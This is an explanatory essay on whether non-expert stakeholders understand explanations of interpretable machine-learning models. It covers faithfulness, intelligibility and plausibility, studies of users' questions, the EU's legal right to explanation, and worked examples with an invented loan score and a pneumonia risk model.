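# Whether non-experts understand explanations of interpretable models: the role of plausibility and the tests of understanding

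## What does an explanation do between a model and its reader?

A predictive model is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns an output, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a loan decision. In machine learning, a computer learns this procedure from past examples. For example, a bank supplies records of old loans and who repaid them, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the outputs fit the records. A small model may have five parameters, but the neural networks behind chatbots have billions, and nobody can tell by reading them why a given input led to a given output.

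An explanation is anything shown or told to a person to help them understand how a model reaches its outputs. Many of the people who need one are non-expert stakeholders, who use a model or are affected by its decisions but have no training in machine learning. They may still know the subject very well, like a nurse who reads a risk score.

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own parts, such as rules or weights, can serve as the explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe such models as glass boxes with explicit logic and human-scale complexity. For other models, people rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards. One common method runs the model on many altered copies of a single case, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model's behaviour near that case. Weld and Bansal (2018) point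 out in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that an interpretable model may predict less well, while an imitation necessarily differs from how the original model works.

### A loan score

An invented loan score is small enough to check by hand. The lender adds up the points and approves the loan if the total is 1 or more.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of at least 30,000 | +2 |
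| A missed payment | −3 |
| Two years in the job | +1 |
| Debts over 10,000 | −1 |

A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all cases. The table and the threshold together provide one, but working out the possible totals gives a more useful one. With a missed payment, the highest possible total is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so a missed payment always means refusal. Without one, an income of at least 30,000 is enough, because the lowest possible total is then 2 − 1 = 1. An applicant with a lower income and no missed payment needs both the two years in the job and debts of no more than 10,000.

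A local explanation covers a single output. Suppose an applicant earns 26,000, has never missed a payment, has three years in the job and owes 12,000. The total is 1 − 1 = 0, so the lender refuses the loan. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed: income 0, payment record 0, job +1, debts −1. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. With debts of 10,000 or less, the applicant would have scored 1 and got the loan. An income of 30,000 would also have been enough, giving a total of 2.

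All of this is correct, but the attribution and the counterfactual could give the applicant different impressions. Income scores zero in the attribution, so a reader might well conclude that it had nothing to do with the refusal, even though another 4,000 a year would have reversed the decision. The zero depends partly on the choice of baseline. If the lender measured contributions against a typical borrower who earns 35,000, the same income would score −2.

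### Why a readable model still needs explaining

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that even a linear formula or a decision tree needs an explanation to mediate between the model's internal state and a person's understanding. For a linear model, they say the explanation consists of the coefficients together with their meanings and interactions. They therefore hold that evaluating a model's explainability requires evaluating particular explanations of it.

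The loan score bears them out, because the table never states that a missed payment always means refusal, and the reader has to derive it. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, attribute the difficulty to how the parts combine. To explain a linear model, they require a statement about each feature ("this one contributes so much per unit") and another about how the contributions combine. "These five add up" is enough for five features, but the same statement about 10,000 features, though still true, gives the reader almost no information unless somebody can sort them into meaningful groups. Merry and colleagues therefore call a model *explainable* if a suitable explanation exists, and *explained* once somebody has produced and verified it.

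Merry and colleagues also define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. Their worked example is PREDICT, a formula for heart-disease risk with 12 predictors that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They explain it in full, but for academics with experience of predictive models, and a patient would need a different explanation.

Decision trees raise a similar problem. A tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. The loan score can be written as a tree with missed payments first, then income, the job and debts. A tree that starts with income could give exactly the same decisions, so the feature at the top is not necessarily the most important one. People tend to assume that it is, according to a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues cited in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for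 High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023).

An explanation mediates between a model and a non-expert reader even when the model is small. Sokol and Vogt call a small tree interpretable only for readers who know the domain and have technical understanding of how the tree operates, which non-expert stakeholders by definition lack. For an engineer with the loan table in hand, the explanation of a small enough model seems to be the model itself, and describing it as a mediator adds nothing.

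### Evidence and interpretation

What, then, does the mediating consist of? Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, adopt an answer from Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*. An explanation is the result of applying an interpretation to some evidence. Evidence is information taken from the model: its parameters, its inputs and outputs, or quantities that it computes along the way. By itself, evidence has no meaning. The interpretation supplies one by describing how the model uses the evidence. For a model *M*, an input *x*, an output *ŷ*, evidence *e* and an interpretation *g*, a local explanation is

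E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

and a global explanation, which does not depend on any one case, is E = g(e, M).

In the loan score, the −1 beside "debts over 10,000" is evidence. "Debts over 10,000 take one point off the total" is a true interpretation of it. "The lender thinks people in debt are irresponsible" is another interpretation, but nothing in the model supports it. Rizzo and colleagues warn about interpretations of this second kind, because people readily explain behaviour by beliefs and intentions, whether or not these are its real causes.

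A reader can also misinterpret an explanation for a more technical reason. Rizzo and colleagues note that the usual reading of a linear formula, in which a larger weight means a larger contribution, assumes that the features share a common scale. Suppose a formula gives 0.0001 per unit of income and 0.5 per year in the job. The second weight is 5,000 times the first, yet a difference of 20,000 in income moves the output by 2, while two more years in the job move it by only 1. A reader who compares only the weights would wrongly conclude that the years in the job contribute more, even though the weights are correct.

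Rizzo and colleagues use the term *explanatory potential* for how much of the path from input to output the evidence accounts for. The full set of weights accounts for the whole path in a linear model, while a subset of a network's parameters might account for, say, 70% of the steps. No interpretation of that subset can explain the rest. Pinto and Paquette add that even a sound interpretation of complete evidence may be too complex for its intended audience.

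Pinto and Paquette's own model shows the gap between the two. It detects students who "game the system" in algebra software, for example by guessing or by extracting answers from the hints. They constrained a neural network so that everything it learned is contained in 132 patterns of student actions. A match with any one pattern flags the student, so the patterns provide complete evidence for each flag. But a learned pattern has 12 marked features on average, compared with about five in similar patterns from a human expert. Pinto and Paquette show how to present the same evidence from one pattern as a grid of cells, a bulleted list, or a few sentences about what the student did. They had not yet tested these formats on readers, so it is unknown which one a teacher would understand best, or whether a teacher would understand any of them.

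### The basic terms

A **mental model** is a person's idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. *Intelligibility and Accountability* (Bellotti and Edwards, 2001) gives the example of a thermostat. If the room is hot and the dial shows a reasonable setting, an owner who knows roughly how the system works concludes that the air conditioner has broken. Someone who believes that a high income makes up for a missed payment has a wrong mental model of the loan score. They will expect an applicant with 80,000 a year and one missed payment to get the loan, but no such applicant will. An explanation succeeds when it corrects a mistake like this, so researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict a model's outputs.

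**Intelligibility** is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation. "Total 0, threshold 1" is clear to a loan officer but means little to an applicant who has never seen the table.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. If the lender told the applicant with 26,000 a year that three years in the job had counted against them, the explanation would be easy to follow but unfaithful, since the time in the job added a point. Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness a reader needs. Pinto and Paquette want any useful explanation to be highly faithful. They cite Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, for the opposing view that an approximation can give particular users enough understanding for a particular task. Faithful explanations are not limited to interpretable models. Sokol and Vogt observe that a post-hoc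 method can use a separate algorithm to compute a counterfactual that is exactly right about the model, though only about that one case.

Writers often conflate two senses of **plausibility**. Pinto and Paquette (2024) use it to mean agreement with human intuition. In this sense, it would be implausible to say that a model flagged a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it to mean how convincing people find the explanation. In either sense, a faithful explanation can be implausible. Weld and Bansal describe an interpretable model of death from pneumonia in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. This was true of the model, but no physician would expect it. The likely cause was that asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment. Pinto and Paquette also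 claim that an explanation must be plausible before it can be intelligible, but this is contested.

**Stability** means that similar inputs get similar explanations. If two students struggle in similar ways on the same problems, a teacher would expect similar explanations of what the model estimates they know. Pinto and Paquette make stability a prerequisite of faithfulness, but allow that a model badly overfitted to noise in its training data might be an exception. Ordinary models seem to produce exceptions too. The loan score's attribution for income jumps from 0 to +2 between incomes of 29,990 and 30,010, so a faithful explanation has to change just as abruptly. Instability is therefore a reason to check an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

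### Two communities, two words

The term "intelligibility" comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Bellotti and Edwards wrote about context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and act on them, for instance by redirecting a person's calls as he moves between offices. They argued that such systems must be able to show people "what they know, how they know it" and what action they are taking as a result. Machine learning researchers settled on "interpretability" and "explainability". The usual definition, which *Sensible AI* (2022) takes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, is the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".

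Both definitions mention people, so the difference is more in priorities than in wording. Pinto and Paquette suggest that technical researchers stress faithfulness because they picture an engineer as the reader, while human-computer interaction researchers stress intelligibility because they picture someone outside the field. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped more than 12,000 papers by what they cite and found the two bodies of research relatively isolated from each other.

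Machine learning researchers were already considering the reader in 1988, when Donald Michie proposed three grades of learning system. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes them. A weak system predicts better as it gets more data. A strong system also states what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong system must also get the user to understand what it has learned, so that user and system together do better than a user who studies the data alone.

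Few researchers check for this. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that only 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%) validated explainability with people. That is probably an undercount, since they examined only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned some form of testing or feedback with people. Some of those 253 reported no human study on the grounds that their model was explainable by design. If Pinto and Paquette are right about mediation, that reason is inadequate, because a model's design cannot show how a reader has interpreted it.

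## Who has to understand the model, and what do they need to know?

A risk analyst and a loan applicant can need different things from the same points table. The analyst wants to know whether the score identifies people who will repay, while the applicant wants the loan or, if refused, to know whether the lender made a mistake. Calling the applicant a "non-expert" doesn't help much in working out what they need to know, because the term describes only what they lack.

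In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) propose describing what a person knows separately from what the person is trying to do. They object to the usual approaches, which place people on a line from novice to expert or sort them by role, such as "creator" or "consumer". A doctor and a patient, for example, both count as consumers of a diagnostic model, though they know very different amounts of medicine.

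### Knowledge and aims

Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from lived experience). It can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, which Suresh and colleagues call the milieu. A loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning but have personal knowledge of their finances that nobody at the lender has. Doctors have formal medical knowledge and experience with other clinical technology. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which this experience helped medical practitioners understand that a model's output would not be perfect.

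People's aims form a hierarchy with three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as improving the model, justifying an action to somebody else or contesting a decision. The bottom level consists of tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. That task can help a doctor decide how much weight to give a diagnosis or help an applicant gather evidence against a refusal. Different types of people can also share an objective, since a lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision too.

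Pinto and Paquette apply the same distinction to education. The table below compares their teacher and student with a doctor and a loan applicant.

| Reader | Relevant knowledge | Aim | What the explanation has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The subject and these particular students | Help a student who is struggling | What the student did that led to the model's output |
| Student | Their own grasp of the subject, and what classmates are doing | Judge whether the software's suggestion is worth following | Why the software made that suggestion |
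| Doctor | Medicine, and experience of other clinical tools | Decide how far to rely on the output, and justify the treatment | The clinical factors in use, and where the model tends to fail |
| Refused loan applicant | Their own finances | Contest the refusal, or get a loan next time | Which data counted, and what would have changed the result |

One person can also have two aims that call for different explanations. In the invented loan score, the applicant with an income of 26,000 and recorded debts of 12,000 misses the threshold by one point. If they want to apply again, it is enough to know that cutting their debts to 10,000 would get them the loan. But if the record is wrong and they owe only 9,000, they should already have been given the loan, and to discover this they need to know that the lender recorded their debts as 12,000. A letter stating only that an income of 30,000 would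 have been enough is true and easy to understand, but it would not help them find the error.

Suresh and colleagues want explanations to cover the milieu as well. They consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it omits, for example, how redlining (the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods) shaped the data. This seems too strong as a general rule. An applicant can work out what the model will do with their case without that history, but they may need it to argue that the model is unfair, so whether to include it depends on what the explanation is for.

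### The questions that designers hear

Another way to find out what readers need is to collect their questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started from the available technology. They reviewed existing explanation methods, wrote down the questions that each could answer, and added questions about a model's data, output and performance. This gave them a "question bank" with nine categories:

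- what data the model learned from
- what it outputs
- how well it performs
- how it works overall
- why it gave this prediction
- why it did not give a different one
- what it would predict if the case changed
- what change would produce a different prediction
- what changes would leave the prediction as it is

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what the users of their products ask. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. They set aside 22 of the other 46 as too particular to one product. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and how other people have experienced the system.

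The designers often ranked "why this prediction?" at the top, and it came up for every product. Users tended to ask it when a prediction surprised them, so they often wanted to know why they had *not* got the result they expected. Common explanation methods handle this question badly. One designer, who worked on a sales tool, complained that a feature attribution could attribute poor predicted sales to a boot cut but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would do better. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked last, especially for users without a background in AI. The designers doubted that lay users could interpret an accuracy figure, and thought these users would rather know whether the model was good enough for a particular job.

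Only three of the 170 questions were counterfactual, but this is weak evidence that people don't want such information. Few commercial products offered it at the time, and Liao and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that people ask for a type of explanation more often once they know it exists. The whole ranking is also second-hand because, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, they asked designers from one company rather than users.

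### The questions that lay people ask

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, put the question to people whom such systems could affect. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, among them job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees, care workers and a doctor. Half considered an Austrian model that predicts a job-seeker's chances of finding work from features such as age, education and nationality. It was built for the public employment agency, which never put it into live use. The other half considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm when they fall.

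Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and could first question the interviewer for half an hour. They asked whatever they liked for the first 15 minutes, and for the rest they could also consult a shortened version of Liao and colleagues' question bank.

| Topic | A typical question | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the intention of deploying it? | 69 |
| Use | How is the system integrated into existing structures? | 89 |
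| Data | What is the source of the training data? | 43 |
| Technical specification | What features does the system consider, and why? | 187 |

(The figure for context seems to leave out nine further questions about whether it was right to deploy the system at all.)

Technical questions were the most common by a wide margin, partly because of the question bank. Participants asked many of them, and most of the questions about data, only after seeing the bank. Nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until then. The bank also confused some participants, who asked 14 questions about the meaning of terms such as "algorithm" and "bias". One could not see how data that a system "was trained on" differed from ordinary input. People did ask about errors and limitations without prompting, and most questions about which features the system used came before they saw the bank. Nearly all of the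 questions about features concerned the employment model. People considering the wristband wanted to know what it could do and whether they could shower with it.

The questions that lay people added to the designers' list were mostly about the institution around the model. Eighteen were about the intention behind the system, and another 28 were about how it would fit into existing organisations, including who would see the data and how anyone could correct a mistake. Counsellors and job-seekers asked what would happen to the conversation between them. An explanation of the model alone cannot answer these questions, because they are about a decision-making process.

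The resulting "XAI Novice Question Bank" (XAI stands for explainable AI) has no entry for "why did I get this result?" or "what would have changed it?", probably because participants were voting on a system that had not yet made any decision about them. They had no surprising result to ask about, though several asked how the employment model would handle their own case. The two banks therefore don't really conflict. Schmude and colleagues recorded what people ask before they accept a system, while Liao and colleagues' designers were mostly describing people who already used one. Neither team interviewed people whom a model had just turned down.

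Most participants did not feel that they understood more after getting answers. Six rated their understanding *lower* after the half hour, and one explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Nine participants still became more confident in their vote. The ratings also meant different things to different people. One retiree, for example, justified a high rating by mentioning late-night television programmes about AI. Others wanted to rely on somebody else's judgement and asked the interviewer how they would have voted.

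### What the law requires

In the European Union, some people have a legal right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, such as the automatic refusal of online credit. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12 requires this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and Article 22 generally lets the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears in the preamble but not in Articles 15 or 22.

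The main authority on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked how, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. This information was easy enough to read, but it did not appear to describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

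An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the data used about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores from the year around hers, so that she could check the account.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from giving an explanation. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the score that CK received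 differed from the one that the operator used, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" require what the previous section called faithfulness, and "intelligible" requires what it called intelligibility. The judgment does not require that the reasons convince the customer or match what she expected.

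The Court objected to *complex* formulas, so a lender with a four-line points table might be allowed to send it to the applicant, as long as it also explained how the table applied to their data. A lender with a longer formula would have to do more, even if an engineer found the formula transparent. Counterfactual information can also be insufficient. The letter about an income of 30,000 tells the applicant how a change in their data would have changed the result, but it doesn't mention debts, and the Court said that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable a person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", which the letter would not help this applicant to do.

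Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for education, employment and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a counsellor who consults a score and then makes up their own mind. It is also closer to what Schmude and colleagues' participants wanted to know about how people would use the system.

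It is now debatable when the right takes effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations of organisations that provide and use Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), notes that the remaining provisions that the amendment did not delay still apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, separate from the main high-risk obligations, which suggests that it already applies. However, it places a duty on organisations that use high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that this duty begins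 with their other duties in December 2027. The GDPR right does not depend on which date is correct.

### What a test has to ask, and of whom

The Court set a standard of understanding but no procedure for checking whether anyone has met it. It also left open whether an explanation must be intelligible to the particular customer or to a typical one. For a refused applicant, though, the standard translates fairly directly into test questions. A tester could give people the explanation of the invented loan refusal and ask which of the applicant's data counted. The tester could then ask whether the refusal would stand if the true debt were 9,000 instead of 12,000 (it would not), or if the applicant had been in the job for five years instead of three (it would). A person could call the letter perfectly clear and still get the last two questions wrong, and Schmude and colleagues' ratings give little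 reason to rely on people's own opinions of how well they understood.

The other readers need different questions. A teacher who can predict which students the software will flag may still not know how to help them, so a test for teachers should include a decision about a student. A test for doctors should include cases where the model tends to fail, to see whether they rely on the model less in those cases. The people taking the test need the relevant knowledge and aim, so a computer science student is a poor substitute for a teacher who knows the class, and a doctor can't stand in for a patient.

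Even a well-chosen test of whether people understand the model would miss part of what lay people asked about. In the Austrian employment system, a counsellor could overrule the model's classification of a job-seeker but had to give a reason. A job-seeker might predict every score correctly without knowing this rule, which may be more useful at the appointment than the ability to predict scores.

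## Must an explanation be plausible before it can be understood?

Pinto and Paquette arrange the qualities of a good explanation in a hierarchy. In their view, a useful explanation must meet a minimum threshold for both intelligibility and faithfulness. They consider plausibility, meaning agreement with human intuition, a prerequisite for intelligibility. The only reason they give is that plausibility is "important to sensemaking", and they cite no experiment to support this. In their later paper on students who game the system, they repeat that an intelligible explanation must be plausible.

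If plausibility is a prerequisite for understanding, then nobody understands an explanation they find implausible. Pinto and Paquette rely on this when they write that a study of people doing realistic tasks can measure an explanation's intelligibility "and, by extension, plausibility". A single case of someone understanding an explanation they find implausible would show that plausibility is not a prerequisite.

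The reason they give is weaker than the claim, though. Plausibility could be important to making sense of an explanation without being indispensable. A reader might take any of three claims from their paper:

- In its strong form, the claim is that people cannot understand an explanation that conflicts with their intuitions.
- A weaker form requires only that the explanation use terms that the reader knows.
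- A causal form is that people understand an explanation more easily when it agrees with their intuitions.

Pinto and Paquette's wording commits them to the strong form.

### The opposite order

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, put understanding first and plausibility last. They define three properties by comparing one model with another:

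- A model is more *comprehensible* if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, drawn at random from the task.
- It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer of the constraints that the person's prior knowledge imposes.
- It is more *plausible* if the person is more likely to accept it.

In their view, a person has to understand a model before checking it against what they know, and will find it implausible if the two conflict. Their example is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days. Anyone with a calendar can apply it correctly, but nothing people know about the weather supports it.

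A model can also be comprehensible and justifiable without being plausible. The prediction that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and agrees with experience, yet people may not accept it as an explanation of a forecast. In an earlier study that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people gave a low rating to a rule that predicted a high quality of life in cities with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. The correlation is reasonable, but it doesn't sound like a reason to enjoy living in a city.

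The two papers use "plausible" differently. Pinto and Paquette use it to mean agreement with intuition, which is closer to justifiability. Even allowing for this difference, the papers disagree. Pinto and Paquette hold that an explanation has to fit what people know before they can understand it, while Fürnkranz and colleagues hold that people have to understand a model before they can tell whether it fits what they know.

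Rizzo and colleagues also put understanding before plausibility. They list how well people understand an explanation's presentation among the factors that influence its plausibility, and they call plausibility important but "not indispensable". Near the end of their paper, though, they describe plausibility as how much the explanation "makes sense to the user and is intelligible". If being plausible includes being intelligible, then Pinto and Paquette's claim that an explanation must be plausible before it can be understood would be circular.

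Fürnkranz and colleagues' order doesn't always hold either, because they define plausibility as acceptance, and people can accept an explanation they don't understand. A patient who hears that a model "took account of your creatinine level" may be satisfied without knowing what creatinine is. But justifiability can't play any part without comprehension, since nobody can check a rule against their knowledge without knowing what the rule is. The argument against Pinto and Paquette depends only on this last point.

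### A loan score with two labels swapped

The invented loan score offers a simple test of the strong form. Suppose someone swaps two of its labels, so that a missed payment now adds one point and two years in the job subtracts three.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of at least 30,000 | +2 |
| Two years in the job | −3 |
| A missed payment | +1 |
| Debts over 10,000 | −1 |

The lender still approves the loan if the total is 1 or more. Almost anyone would find this score implausible, but the arithmetic is the same as before. An applicant with two years in the job can reach at most 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the lender refuses everyone in steady work. Someone who has just started a job, earns 26,000, owes nothing and has always paid on time also scores 0 and is refused. If they miss a payment, they score 1 and get the loan.

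A reader who can work this out has a correct mental model of the score. They can predict its outputs, describe a change that would alter them, and say what is absurd about it. People might make a few more mistakes with this table than with the original, such as subtracting a point for a missed payment out of habit. But a few mistakes would not amount to the failure of understanding that the strong form predicts.

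Pinto and Paquette could reply that somebody who adds up points need not understand the features or what the model is for. They point out that a person can predict the outputs of a very simple model from its parameters alone, without understanding either. Their own questionnaire replaced the names of the features with codes such as "v07", and they concede that this made it impossible to evaluate plausibility and weakened the case that the test measured anything beyond "surface-level understanding".

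This reply applies better to the questionnaire than to the swapped score. Someone who reads the swapped table knows what a missed payment is, and could explain the score to a friend or pick out the applicants it treats unfairly. They lack only a reason why any lender would want such a score. The original table gave no reasons either, but readers could supply them from what they know about lending. Perhaps a person doesn't fully understand a rule until they see why it makes sense. If so, plausibility would be part of what "understanding" means, and the claim that understanding requires plausibility would be true by definition.

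A similar difficulty arises with Pinto and Paquette's example of an implausible explanation, in which a model flags a student as disengaged for doing well on a problem. They count gaming the system as a type of disengagement, and a student who games it by extracting the answers from the hints could easily do well on the problem. A teacher who thinks of this might go from finding the explanation absurd to finding it reasonable, even though they understood what it meant all along.

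### The asthma rule

Pinto and Paquette also write that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, such as overfitting. This is a good reason to want faithful explanations, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that an explanation must be plausible before it can be understood, because someone has to understand the implausible explanation to find the problem.

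The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower risk is a real case of this. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trace it to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's methods learned readable rules from patient records, including the one about asthma.

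The rule described a true pattern in the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to admission. A hospital that followed it would be more likely to send asthma patients home, without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

To reject the rule, someone had to understand that it lowered the predicted risk for people with asthma and work out how this would affect admissions before they could use medical knowledge to see that the result was wrong. If people could not understand implausible rules, this one would only have confused them. In the slides for the talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) calls the intelligibility of the rules the key to the discovery.

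The project also had neural networks, which were more accurate than the readable models. Caruana and colleagues compare them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too and knew several ways to correct it, but they chose not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to send them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find the weight for asthma and change it.

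Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer readable model on 9,847 patients from the same project. The model has a graph of risk for each feature and for some pairs of features, and it sums their values to make a prediction. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before removing anything from the model.

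The graph for heart rate puzzled its readers for another reason. The model didn't seem to distinguish between rates from 40 to 120, and 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. When they checked the data, they found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever entered the data had put down zero for every rate that seemed normal. The readers had to investigate before they could make sense of the graph, which is decent evidence that implausibility can slow understanding, but the implausibility also gave them a reason to investigate.

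The asthma story is limited evidence about non-experts, because its readers were specialists and nobody measured how well they understood the rule. A patient who doesn't know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous might understand the rule just as easily and see nothing wrong with it.

### What an explanation can convey without intuitions

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) give a formal account of what this kind of knowledge contributes. Their main conclusion is that explanations cannot help people make better decisions than the model's predictions alone would, unless people bring their own intuitions about the task. This seems to support Pinto and Paquette, but the details are less favourable to the claim that an explanation must be plausible before it can be understood.

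For a case *X*, they distinguish three things that a person might understand:

- the true answer, *Y* = *f*(*X*)
- the model's prediction, *Ŷ* = *g*(*X*)
- the model's error, *Z*, which is 1 if *Y* and *Ŷ* differ and 0 if they agree

In the loan example, *Y* is whether the applicant would repay, *Ŷ* is what the points table predicts, and *Z* is whether the table is wrong about this applicant. The person makes their own guess about each and may have intuitions about the task, such as that people with steady jobs tend to repay. The explanation *E* comes only from the model *g*.

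Chen and colleagues' first theorem covers a person who cannot see the model's prediction, *Ŷ*. An explanation, *E*, can improve this person's guess at *Ŷ* even if they have no intuitions about the task. Without an explanation, nothing connects their guess to how *g* works. *E* provides that connection because it is derived from *g*.

The second theorem covers a person who can already see the prediction. Unless this person has intuitions about the task, *E* cannot improve their guess at *Y* or *Z*. The proof assumes that *Ŷ* is the best prediction the model can make. Since *E* comes only from the model, it contains no further information about the true answer. A person with no intuitions can therefore do no better than accept every prediction.

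Chen and colleagues illustrate both theorems with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in a text that the model has labelled as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the label, and use that to predict how the model will label other texts. But the alien learns nothing about what sport is or when the model is wrong.

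Intelligibility concerns the model, so the relevant theorem is the first, which requires no intuitions about the task. The alien cannot judge whether the explanation is plausible, yet it can learn from it how the model behaves. This counts against the strong form, but only in principle, because the theorem is about what a perfectly rational reader could learn, and real people may learn much less. The alien also has to know what highlighting means, but Chen and colleagues don't count such general abilities as intuitions, a term they limit to intuitions about the task.

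The second theorem shows that people need knowledge of the task to judge whether a model is right, but they don't need the explanation to agree with that knowledge. Chen and colleagues give the example of the intuition that race should not be used to predict whether someone will reoffend. If an explanation shows that a model relied on race, it conflicts with this intuition, and as with the asthma rule, the conflict is a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

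People can learn something about the world from a counterintuitive explanation. One model that Chen and colleagues discuss was trained to detect fake hotel reviews, and it treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This seems arbitrary until one knows that the fakes in the dataset were written by people paid to invent stays at Chicago hotels. People who invent a stay are less likely to mention details more specific than the city, such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out learns something about deception. The reader has to understand that the model relied on "Chicago" before looking for the reason, and the explanation becomes plausible only once the reader finds it.

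Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 adults in the United States. Participants used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a model's prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features. For 106 of them, the features appeared only as "feature A" and "feature B". This group had little basis for disagreeing with the model and agreed with it 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the group that saw the real names.

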